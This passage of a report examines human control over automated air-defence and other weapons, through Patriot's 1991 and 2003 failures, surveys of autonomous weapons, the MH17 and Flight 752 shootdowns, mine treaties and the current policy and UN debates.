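| Whose decision was enough | The officer in charge of the operations room, to defend the ship | The captain, who also had an admiral's agreement | Whoever put the gun in automatic | The captain |
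| Time to decide | About 2 minutes from the first launch | 3 minutes 40 seconds after Rogers learned of the aircraft; under a minute at the end | About 5 seconds to stop a burst at a subsonic target | Minutes at most |

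## The Patriot system, 1991–2003 and since

The US Army came to rely on automatic firing more than most ships' captains did. After the 1991 Gulf War it freely used automatic mode in Patriot, its main defence against ballistic missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down Iraqi missiles but also two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. They hit the second aircraft after commanders had added an approval step meant to give people the final decision, so the case is a test of whether such a step restores human judgement.

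### From radar to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station on a truck. Riggs (2004), a Texas television journalist who travelled with a battery in 2003, described in *Blue On Blue* a lieutenant and a specialist side by side at screens in the station. The lieutenant was in charge of the engagement, and the specialist selected targets for identification. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries.

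John Hawley, the Army psychologist who led the 2005 primer on supervising automation, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. An engagement, as Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, sets it out, goes roughly as follows:

1. The radar scans the sky and detects an object.
2. The computer classifies the object, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, from its flight path and other characteristics. These include whether it answers an IFF query.
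3. The crew compare the classification with what they know from elsewhere and with their rules of engagement.
4. In semi-automatic mode, nothing happens until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.
5. While the interceptor is in flight, the operator can still abort it.

Patriot has no fully manual mode in this scheme.

Patriot's automatic mode took its logic from Safeguard, the nuclear missile defence of the 1970s. Safeguard was built to fight at the edge of space, where almost anything its radars tracked during a war would have been hostile. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. Hawley calls Patriot's rules "brittle" because they handle clear cases well and ambiguous ones badly. In automatic mode, the crew also has few ways to influence an engagement other than stopping it. When the Army fielded Patriot in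 January 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

This changed in 1988, when the Army began upgrading Patriot to intercept short-range ballistic missiles. Those engagements are too fast and complicated for an operator to take part in each step, and a crew that tried to would probably miss.

### Dhahran, and the reputation Patriot brought home

In the 1991 war, crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraq's Scud missiles. On 25 February a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery that should have protected them did not fire.

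Investigators from GAO, Congress's auditor, traced the failure to the battery's clock. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary the digits of 0.1 go on for ever, as those of one third do in decimals. The computer cut them off to fit its 24-bit memory register, so each tenth came out about 0.000000095 seconds short. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths, so the error had grown to

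$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 0.000000095 \approx 0.34\ \text{seconds}.$$

A Scud travelling at about 1,700 metres a second covers nearly 600 metres in that time. After detecting the missile, the radar searched for it where the computer predicted it would be, found nothing, and dropped it. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock. Israeli users had warned two weeks earlier that accuracy declined over long runs, and corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. No choice of mode would have helped, because the crew could not approve or veto a shot at a missile that the computer had discarded.

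Patriot kept its good reputation after Dhahran. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, argued from film of the engagements that Patriot had missed many of its targets, but the Army left the war, in Hawley's words, "very full of itself". Crews had reported near misses with friendly aircraft while Patriot was in automatic mode, but the reports were anecdotal and none of the incidents had killed anyone. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, describes a culture that taught crews to value "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Army also cut crew training and staffed the crews with less experienced people.

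Hawley had written a working paper in 1992 warning against this course. He gave it to the officer who led the Army's inquiry into the events of 2003, and one of the inquiry's technical specialists told him it had predicted everything that happened.

### Three incidents in 2003

Patriot's task in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, crews were not assigned to defend against aircraft. They could, however, protect themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The United States had up to 40 Patriot units in the region, and its allies had 22.

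Signs of trouble appeared before the invasion. In Kuwait, Riggs watched soldiers study the symbol of an incoming missile until an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted at them not to shoot. They told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks, but according to an internal Army briefing that Riggs quotes, nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

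Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. The crew checked for a friendly identification signal (IFF), received none, and fired in what they believed was self-defence. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, explains why the aircraft did not answer the battery's IFF signals. Its encrypted Mode 4 IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could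 reach its battalion only by radio, through a neighbouring battery.

According to the inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley's 2007 account puts the time at under ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. The inquiry thought that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. American investigators found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

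On 25 March 2003 a Patriot radar targeted an American F-16, and the pilot fired on the radar, FlightGlobal reported. He believed it was part of an enemy missile system. Nobody died. This time the pilot made the mistake, but Patriot contributed by treating a friendly aircraft as a possible target.

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his Navy F/A-18 back from a mission near Karbala. He had written to his mother about staying clear of Patriot batteries. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computers stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

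A battery and the battalion command post displayed an incoming ballistic missile. A second battery, closer to the front, then detected it too and concluded that it was itself the target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes an official summary saying that these reports made the operators "increasingly confident". The officer directing the battle from the command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The battery's computer, still in automatic mode, fired at once, and White died when his aircraft was hit.

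The official summary says that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley says that the officer only wanted the launchers prepared, and either did not know or forgot that the battery was in automatic mode. The accounts differ over what the officer intended, but both fit the same sequence of events, because under those settings an order to prepare the launchers had the same effect as an order to fire.

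They also differ over what the radar had detected. In the official version, operators mistook White's aircraft for a missile. Hawley thinks that interference between radars created a false track, and that the interceptor flew to where the missile was predicted to be, turned on its seeker, and locked on to the nearest real object. Riggs reported that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so investigators may never settle the question.

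| | Tornado, 23 March | F-16, 25 March | F/A-18, 2 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken identity | The battery took the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile | The pilot took the battery for an enemy one | The battery took the aircraft, or a false track near it, for a ballistic missile |
| IFF | No Mode 4 reply; the battery lacked Mode 1 codes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Battery's mode | Automatic, according to Breaking Defense; the British inquiry describes the crew as launching the missile | Unclear | Automatic, with launchers on standby until the order |
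| Time to decide | About a minute, or under 10 seconds | Unclear | Seconds |
| Deaths | 2 | 0 | 1 |

### What the figure of 18% measures

Hawley's team often cited a "fratricide rate" of 18%, fratricide being the destruction of friendly forces by their own side. American Patriot units fired at eleven targets during the invasion. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights in the same period, which gives a very different figure:

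$$\frac{2}{11}\approx 18\%,\qquad \frac{2}{41{,}000}\approx 0.005\%.$$

A pilot setting out on a mission had about one chance in 20,000 of being shot down by a Patriot, while a Patriot crew about to fire had nearly one chance in five of aiming at a friendly aircraft. Both figures are correct, but the crew's is more relevant to human control because it measures the risk at the moment when a person could have intervened.

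The two figures are so far apart because friendly aircraft outnumbered hostile missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a very rare error accounts for a large share of the shots. For the crew's risk to fall to 1% with the same nine missiles, Patriot could have wrongly engaged only about one flight in 450,000, an error rate some 22 times lower. Two accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the 18% excludes the F-16 because the battery did not fire.

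The Defense Science Board could call Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success" because it judged eight of the nine interceptions successful and the ninth probably so, and no Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged did any damage. Crews also did not fire when there was nothing to protect. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes a military spokesperson as saying that crews let another six Iraqi missiles go because of where the missiles were going to land.

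### Why the crews fired

The British inquiry, the Defense Science Board and Hawley's team agreed on much of what went wrong, but they focused on different causes.

The British inquiry listed several factors that contributed to the one accident it examined. The programmed description of an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, and the inquiry thought it should have covered only those Iraq was known to have. The Patriot crew had trained on generic threats and had little practice in spotting false alarms. Planners had routed the Tornado home without considering where the Patriot batteries were. In the inquiry's view, any one of several corrections might have saved the aircraft, and a working Mode 4 would certainly have done so.

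The Defense Science Board was more worried about the network. Mode 4 had performed badly in many exercises before the war, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had shown the resolve to fix it. Commanders tended to assume that Patriot, Aegis ships and radar aircraft shared what they detected, but the necessary links and software did not exist, so a battery could be "very much alone". The panel also thought that a largely automatic system, with operators trained to trust it, suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

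Hawley's team traced the failures further back, to what it called "undisciplined automation". Designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, without working out what those tasks were or whether a person could do them. Tests had shown for years that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. The designers did not fully correct this, the Army did not cover it in training, and everyone assumed that the crews would catch the errors. The Army's inquiry criticised training that consisted of "rote drills".

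The loss of the F/A-18 helps to choose between these explanations. Better communications would probably have helped the isolated crew that shot down the Tornado, but those who shot down White were in touch with their command post and with each other, and sharing reports made them more confident in their mistake. The reports came from radars of the same type, which may have been interfering with one another, so they were not independent evidence. NORAD's officers had recognised the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 because they could check a different kind of sensor. Connecting more Patriot radars does not provide that check, but connecting Patriot to other systems, as the Defense Science Board wanted, might.

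Hawley's explanation fits both shootdowns, because in each case people accepted a classification that they had neither the training nor the time to question. He is not a neutral witness, since the accidents bore out a warning he gave in 1992, which the Army had not acted on. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained its crews to trust the system. In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis on the Tornado, McCarthy (2013) warns against looking only for broken parts, because accidents can happen when every component works as designed. Patriot's software applied its criteria to the Tornado correctly, but the criteria were wrong.

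### Did the extra step restore judgement?

Keeping the launchers on standby seemed to return the system from level 4 to level 3, because no missile could launch until a person acted. Hawley describes this as a "second look", but there was none in White's case. If Hawley is right about the order, the officer did not know that he was making the decision to fire.

The step failed partly because of how commanders had improvised it. Returning a launcher to ready both prepared it to fire and gave consent for it to fire. In a crisis an officer will want to prepare the launcher early but wait before consenting, and under this arrangement that was impossible.

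A clearer button would not have solved the whole problem, because the officer had only seconds to decide and everything he knew came from screens that agreed with one another. Riggs reports that the crew could have opened another display to see whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked. If the officer had been prompted to confirm the launch, he would very probably have done so. Paul Scharre, an analyst of military AI, told Breaking Defense that an inattentive supervisor provides only "the illusion of human judgment". These soldiers were paying attention, but they had only the machine's conclusion on which to base a judgment.

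Riggs describes two later events in which Patriot officers held fire. Minutes after White's death, the symbol for the aircraft he had been flying with also changed to a missile on the screen of a battery about 100 miles to the south. Its officers had orders to launch, but they were farther away and had more time, so they waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. The next day, fifteen missiles appeared at once on the screen of the battery that had shot White down, and its officers could not reach their command post. They had authority to fire on their own, but they no longer trusted the system and held back. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft.

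Riggs relied on unnamed Army sources for these accounts, so they need confirmation. If they are accurate, time restored judgement in one case and distrust did in the other. The standby rule may still have helped, because with launchers on standby a doubtful crew can prevent a shot by waiting, whereas in ordinary automatic mode it has to intervene.

### The dangerous middle ground

Hawley borrows the phrase "dangerous middle ground" for systems that lie between manual control and automation reliable enough to run alone. Aiming by eye forces a gunner to stay practised and alert, while a perfectly reliable machine would need no operator. Patriot still needs one, but only for the rare cases that its rules handle badly, and watching a screen prepares the operator least for those cases.

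Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's team to investigate, described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After hours of doing little, an operator must notice that something is wrong, work out what the machine is doing and why, and decide whether to overrule it. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, call this the Catch-22 of supervision, because designers automate a task they think a machine does better than people and then ask people to decide when the machine is wrong.

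Hawley wants crews to learn from experience when Patriot is reliable and when it needs checking. He does not think the Army should have kept the system in semi-automatic mode, because many missiles arriving together would overwhelm operators who tried to approve each shot, and a crew that trusts the system too little can fail as badly as one that trusts it too much. Learning when to trust it takes years of practice on difficult cases, so armies have to accept that training costs rise with automation, although they often buy automation in the hope of cutting them.

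A shortage of time limits how much the training Hawley recommends can help. An expert recognises a suspicious track faster than a novice, but expertise does not help if the crew must decide before the evidence arrives. Training is therefore more valuable when a crew has a minute, as the British inquiry thought the crew that shot down the Tornado had, than when it has five seconds. Hawley doubts that anyone can supervise such a system reliably, and expects some accidents to continue.

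### Changes since 2003

After White's death, the US Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, took away their authority to fire without specific permission for each engagement, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since a ballistic missile could land before permission arrived. Iraq fired no missiles afterwards that tested the rule. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017, which makes this one of the clearer cases of authority moving up the chain of command and staying there.

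Engineers also replaced the standby arrangement with a feature called Weapon Safe. The launchers can stay ready, but an operator has to consent explicitly to each engagement, so readying them no longer causes them to fire. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley called it "a step back from fully automated engagement operations".

New software, PDB-6, was meant to correct many of the faults that had appeared in Iraq. The Army had decided that two people in a truck were too few to make these decisions, so in 2006 it tested the software together with a larger battalion control room modelled on those of Aegis cruisers. Hawley reports that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. Army evaluators concluded that the new version demanded more skill than the Army's training provided, but the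 request to release it mostly omitted this problem.

The content of training improved more than its length increased. Instructors added scenarios like the incidents of 2003 and taught crews how to question the system's classification of a target. But the Army continued to move soldiers to other jobs before they became expert, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that crews still made similar mistakes in tests whenever events departed from the script.

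Patriot has had much harder use since 2003. Ukraine has fired it at Russian missiles and aircraft since 2023, and in June 2025 American crews used it to defend Al Udeid air base in Qatar against Iranian ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board had expected future wars to combine missile defence with air defence in this way, and recommended more operator control for that reason. Counts of interceptions cannot show whether crews gained that control. The number of false or friendly tracks that reached their screens, and how many the crews rejected, would be better evidence.

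Formal control over Patriot recovered after 2003. With Weapon Safe on, the system needed an operator's consent to fire, rather than firing unless an operator vetoed it. Permission to fire also moved from a battery or battalion to the Air Force. The later tests suggest that the quality of operators' judgement in giving consent recovered much less.

| Measure | 1984 guidance | March 2003, before the Tornado | 2 April 2003 | After 2003 |
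|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of automation | 3 | 4 | 3 on paper; 4 once the launchers were ready | 3 with Weapon Safe; 4 in automatic mode without it |
| Most junior person whose decision was enough | An operator, within the rules of engagement | The battery's crew, in self-defence | The officer directing the battle at the battalion command post | The Air Force controlling authority, at least until 2017 |
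| Time to decide | Longer against aircraft than against missiles | About a minute, or under 10 seconds | Seconds | Still seconds against a short-range ballistic missile |

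## Automation across many weapons: what the surveys show

Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx are well known partly because they have hit the wrong aircraft, so they may not be typical of other weapons. Three surveys between 2016 and 2021 covered a wider range. They show that automatic firing is common in air defence and that many countries own weapons capable of it. They provide much weaker evidence of how often crews use it and whether that use has increased.

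### Three ways of counting

Heather Roff, then at Arizona State University, surveyed deployed weapons after the International Committee of the Red Cross asked for more data. Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations (UN) for three years, but usually mentioned only two or three that were already in service. According to *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016), Roff listed 284 deployed weapons and recorded whether each had about 20 capabilities, such as homing, identifying targets and firing. She combined these records into three indices: self-mobility (moving unaided), self-direction (identifying targets) and self-determination (setting goals and planning). Most "smart" weapons had high values on the first two, but few if any on the third.

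*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), covers a wider range of systems but leaves out most guided munitions, such as torpedoes and cruise missiles, because there were too many to research. It includes 381 military systems, more than half of which carry no weapons. The researchers looked for at least three independent sources on each system and graded the reliability of what they found.

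Bode and Watts, whose study of air defence failures includes Iran Air Flight 655, described 28 air defence systems in detail and traced how upgrades had changed them.

| | Roff | SIPRI | Bode and Watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2016 | 2017 | 2021 |
| Entries | 284 weapons in service | 381 systems: 175 armed, 195 unarmed, 11 unclear | 28: 11 close-in, 11 area defence, 6 against ballistic missiles |
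| Origin | Major manufacturers in the United States, Russia, China, France and Germany | Mainly 12 large arms-producing countries | Leading developers, with 12 of the 28 from the United States or Russia |
| Method | Yes-or-no coding of capabilities | Classification by function and development status | Written description of each system and its upgrades |

SIPRI found that 154 of its systems could do at least part of the work of targeting by themselves. Of these, 24 were not known to be armed. Among the remaining 130, 50 only advised a person, 49 could attack without direct human involvement, and for 31 the researchers could not tell. The share of these armed systems that could fire by themselves therefore lies between

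$$\frac{49}{130}\approx 38\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{49+31}{130}\approx 62\%.$$

Most of the 31 uncertain cases were air defence systems, the group most relevant to this report. The 49 were mainly weapons that protected ships, bases or vehicles from incoming projectiles, and people normally supervised them.

SIPRI's dataset includes 56 air defence systems, and the institute found that at least 89 countries owned automatic ones. It traces these systems to the Mark 56, an American anti-aircraft system from the Second World War, and considers the basic principle unchanged since then. A radar follows an object, and a computer compares the object's speed and path with set criteria. Better radars and computers have let the systems track and assess more targets at once.

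### Six seconds and 36 targets

Bode and Watts could not observe crews at work, so they used two indirect measures of human control. The first is response time, the interval between detecting a target and firing at it in automatic mode. Five of the close-in systems they surveyed reportedly take about six seconds. The second is the number of targets a system can handle at once. The Russian S-400 can reportedly engage 36, with a response time of nine or ten seconds. A person checking all 36 in turn within ten seconds would have less than a third of a second for each.

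Both proxies describe the machine's limits, and the first can mislead. Suppose that a threat will arrive in *A* seconds and that the system needs *r* seconds to respond. Ignoring the interceptor's flight time, the person has roughly

$$t_{\text{approve}}\approx A-r,\qquad t_{\text{veto}}\approx r.$$

At level 3 of the five-level scale, the crew has to approve the shot, so a faster machine gives them more time to decide because they can wait longer before starting it. At level 4, the machine fires unless the crew stops it, so a faster machine gives them less time. If a missile is 83 seconds away and the machine responds in 6 seconds, the crew has about 77 seconds to decide at level 3 and 6 seconds at level 4.

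The S-400's long range can also give its crew time that the proxy does not capture. An aircraft 250 km away and flying at 250 metres a second would take nearly 17 minutes to arrive. The system can fire in ten seconds, but the crew may have much longer to identify the aircraft.

### Has control become meaningless?

Bode and Watts conclude from their catalogue and the accidents that human control over air defence has become "meaningless" in some situations. They mean both that operators cannot deliberate at the speeds involved and that control has come to mean less over the years. This happened as engineers added functions through successive upgrades, not through any single decision.

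They also argue that these habits have set a norm for what is acceptable, without any formal agreement. If armed forces have for decades treated a few seconds of supervision as adequate, diplomats trying to define adequate control may find that this practice has already set the standard.

The term they are defending, "meaningful human control", comes from Article 36, a British campaign group that introduced it in 2013. Article 36 left it open on purpose, to start a discussion about what control should involve. Later proposals divide it into three parts:

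- Control through design limits the kinds of target a weapon can attack and makes its behaviour predictable.
- Control through conditions limits where, when and for how long it operates.
- Control through human decisions requires somebody who understands the weapon and can intervene.

Bode and Watts consider the third part decisive. Others, including some who want strict limits on autonomous weapons, give more weight to the first two. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition seeking a treaty, judged that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to remain under meaningful control because they work within narrow limits in fairly controlled surroundings, they attack munitions rather than people, and a person can override them. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, likewise observes that early automatic air defences raised far fewer legal and ethical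 concerns.

This argument is good for a gun that shoots at missiles over an empty sea, where a delay could sink the ship and a mistaken target is usually another piece of metal. The argument is much weaker for Patriot or Aegis, which also shoot at aircraft with people on board. Patriot also had limits, but they were too broad, and a British crew died because their aircraft fell within them. The override is the weakest of the three safeguards, because a six-second window for a veto protects people only if somebody already suspects a mistake.

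The campaign openly gave reasons for accepting these weapons, which also counts against the idea of an *unspoken* norm. But official statements can obscure how much a person really decides. In 2014 a British government minister told the House of Lords that even Phalanx needed a human to authorise the release of weapons. In automatic mode, that authorisation can amount to switching the gun on, perhaps hours before a target appears.

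The evidence for a steady loss of human control over time is weaker than the word "meaningless" suggests. Bode and Watts write more cautiously of what "appears to be a general trend" in some decisions. Crews could already let Phalanx fire by itself in 1980, so the highest available level of automation for close-in guns has not risen since then, although more countries now own them. Upgrades can also help people to judge. For example, the makers of the French Crotale system added an infrared camera that lets operators see whether a mark on the radar is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. That description comes from the manufacturer, which was promoting its product, but the Patriot crews of 2003 did lack a second kind of sensor.

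Roff objects to describing human control as having a human "in the loop". She told Conn that somebody always decides to use a weapon, and that nobody expects an aircraft to leave its hangar and start a war by itself. Asking whether a person is in the loop can therefore distract from what that person has to judge. For Roff, a commander has a moral duty to take precautions and weigh the harm to civilians in each attack, and cannot pass that duty to a machine. Her objection also applies to the five-level scale, which identifies who acts but not whether they understand what they are doing.

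### Two airliners

On 17 July 2014 a Soviet-designed Buk anti-aircraft missile system shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 (MH17) over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. On 8 January 2020 an Iranian crew fired two missiles from a Tor-M1, a smaller system, at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 on board. Bode and Watts treat both as failures of people working with automated equipment. They could not establish which operating mode either crew was using, and they wrote before several official inquiries had finished.

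The Buk launcher was operating alone in a field, without the larger radar and command vehicle that normally accompany it and without information about civil flights. Its crew could see that something was flying at about 33,000 feet, but probably not what it was. Separatists had shot down more than ten Ukrainian military aircraft in the previous month, so the crew may have expected another.

The official findings support much of this. The Dutch Safety Board identified the weapon in 2015, and investigators later traced the launcher to a Russian anti-aircraft brigade. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence of murder for helping to obtain and deploy the launcher. The European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible in July 2025 and found that the crew had probably fired on purpose, mistakenly believing MH17 was a military aircraft. However, investigators never publicly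 identified the crew members, so their orders and what they saw on their screens remain unknown.

More is known about the Iranian crew, although much of it comes from Iran's own investigation. Iran had just attacked American forces in Iraq, and Iranian commanders had warned air defence units that cruise missiles might be coming. An Iranian general said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. Bode and Watts infer that the system was probably in manual mode, because an airliner climbing out of Tehran does not fly like a cruise missile and should not have met the computer's criteria for one.

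Iran's civil aviation investigators reported in 2021 that the crew had moved the unit and failed to realign it with north. The resulting error of about 105 degrees made an airliner leaving Tehran appear to be approaching it. The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through. He fired about 20 seconds later without the required permission, and again about half a minute after that. A Canadian government team found no evidence of a premeditated attack. It blamed Iran's military and civil authorities for the conditions that made the mistake possible, including their decision to keep the airspace open.

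| | MH17, 2014 | Flight 752, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Level of automation | Probably 2 or 3 | Probably 2 or 3 |
| Whose decision was enough | The launcher's crew, possibly on orders from above | The operator, in breach of procedure |
| Time to decide | Unknown | About 20 seconds after he tried to report the target |

In both cases people very probably decided to fire, so a rule requiring a human decision would not have saved either aircraft. The cases support requiring operators to understand the situation, but they are weaker evidence that automation reduced that understanding. An isolated crew with a misaligned radar and no list of airline flights could have made the same mistake with 1950s equipment. A link to civil air traffic control or a closed airspace would have helped more than slower equipment.

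### What a list of weapons leaves out

A weapon's capabilities do not show how its crew uses it. The oldest automatic air defence system that SIPRI found still in use was the Soviet S-75, introduced in 1957. An S-75 killed Major Anderson over Cuba in 1962, when two generals debated whether to shoot and a lieutenant fired the missile. A modern survey would count the S-75 as automatic, but that shootdown depended on human judgement throughout. Armed forces also keep their rules of engagement secret and change them often, so researchers can rarely find out what a crew is allowed to do on a given day.

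Surveys of current weapons also miss the ones that armed forces have given up. Roff counted only weapons in service, and the 28 systems in Bode and Watts's catalogue do not include BOMARC or Safeguard. This can create a false trend. Suppose that half of 20 weapon types introduced in the 1960s were automatic, and that armed forces have since retired nine of the ten automatic types and four of the other ten. A researcher who examined the survivors would find one automatic type out of seven, or 14%. If half of the newer types are also automatic, the automatic share would seem to have more than tripled, even though it was the same among the weapons introduced in each period.

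Secrecy keeps other systems out of the surveys. Bode and Watts left out the A-135, which defends Moscow against nuclear missiles, because they could find almost nothing about its automation. Publicity distorts what is known about the rest, since a manufacturer has reason to exaggerate a weapon's autonomy to buyers and play it down to diplomats. Governments can also choose a convenient definition of autonomy. The British armed forces once reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that understand "higher-level intent and direction", a standard by which a survey in 2017 would have found no autonomous weapons.

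Finally, a count of types gives a rare weapon as much weight as a common one. Manufacturers had sold over 850 Phalanx guns by 2017 but only 63 of the similar Goalkeeper, yet each counts as one entry. Measuring human control over force as a whole would require the number of weapons in use, the hours they spent in each mode and the number of shots they fired. Showing a trend would also require the same figures for an earlier date.

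*Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023) begins to fill some of the gaps by covering 24 weapons that circle over an area before diving on a target. But it too draws on brochures and official factsheets, which include only what manufacturers and governments choose to publicise.

### Mines, and the laws against them

The mine is a much older automatic weapon than any of these, and armies and navies were using it long before 1945. Its sensor may be only a pressure plate, but it is at level 5 because once somebody has armed it, it explodes when a target sets it off and nobody can intervene. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022) notes that designers first automated targeting mainly at sea and in the air, where there is less to confuse a sensor, and names landmines as an exception.

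Governments were already trying to limit the loss of control in 1907, when a convention signed at The Hague banned drifting contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. Anchored mines had to become harmless if they broke loose. A 1996 agreement applied a similar idea to anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, requiring at least 90% of them to destroy themselves within 30 days. These rules allow a weapon to act without a person but limit how long it can do so, as some proposals for autonomous weapons do today.

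The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty went further and prohibited all anti-personnel mines, which it defines as mines that explode because a person is present, comes close or touches them. A charge that a soldier sets off after seeing the target is still legal, so the treaty in effect bans the automatic trigger. More than 160 countries joined, though not the United States, Russia or China, and members destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The treaty clearly restored human control in member countries, changing what their soldiers could do for decades.

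Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty because they feared a Russian attack. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not provide for suspension and does not let a country at war withdraw until the war ends.

Human control over this weapon has therefore both increased and decreased, and computers had little to do with either change. Governments gave up the automatic trigger when they thought they could do without it. Five of them reclaimed the right to use it when their long land borders with Russia or its ally Belarus seemed hard to defend.

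### American policy and the UN talks

The United States allows autonomous weapons and does not require a person to approve every shot. Its 2023 directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which vary with the weapon and the circumstances. Senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before development and again before the armed forces receive it, but the deputy defense secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. President Trump ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026, which was due by early September.

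This policy restrains the development of new weapons more than the use of old ones. It can stop the Pentagon from fielding a poorly tested system, but it sets no minimum for an operator's knowledge or time to think.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons. Decisions require consensus, so any one country can block them. In 2023 the members told their expert group to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in November 2026. Many governments support banning autonomous weapons that people cannot adequately control and regulating the rest. In December 2024, 166 countries in the General Assembly voted to hold further talks in New York, while Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force in late 2026.

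The terms for human control are still disputed. "Meaningful" suggests a standard that a particular weapon might fail, while "appropriate" leaves more to the judgment of the government using the weapon. If Bode and Watts are right about the influence of existing practice, an agreement that exempts air defence could preserve the kind of supervision that failed with Patriot. But an agreement that required careful deliberation before every shot would leave ships almost defenceless against fast missiles, and few navies would accept it.

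### Automatic firing in recent wars

The Patriot engagements of 1991 and 2003 are still among the best-documented cases of automatic firing in war. Later evidence is usually less complete. In January 2024 the Phalanx gun on the American destroyer *Gravely* shot down a Houthi cruise missile about a mile from the ship. Phalanx can fire in manual or automatic mode, so the interception alone does not establish whether a person fired it.

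The most famous claim that an autonomous weapon attacked people comes from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the government had used weapons including the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against retreating troops in 2020. The panel said these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that the Kargu-2 was in an autonomous mode or that it had killed anyone, though newspapers concluded that a robot had hunted down people by itself for the first time.

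In Ukraine, mines are probably still the weapon that most often strikes without anyone deciding to strike. Russia has also used a newer type, the POM-3, which detects the vibration of footsteps, so nobody has to step on it to set it off.

Both sides in that war have fitted small attack drones with software that follows a target after jamming cuts the radio link. A pilot typically chooses a target vehicle on a video screen, and the drone steers itself for the last part of the flight. The attack is at level 3 when the pilot confirms the target and level 5 once the link is gone. The pilot has chosen the target but can no longer call off the attack if civilians come into view.
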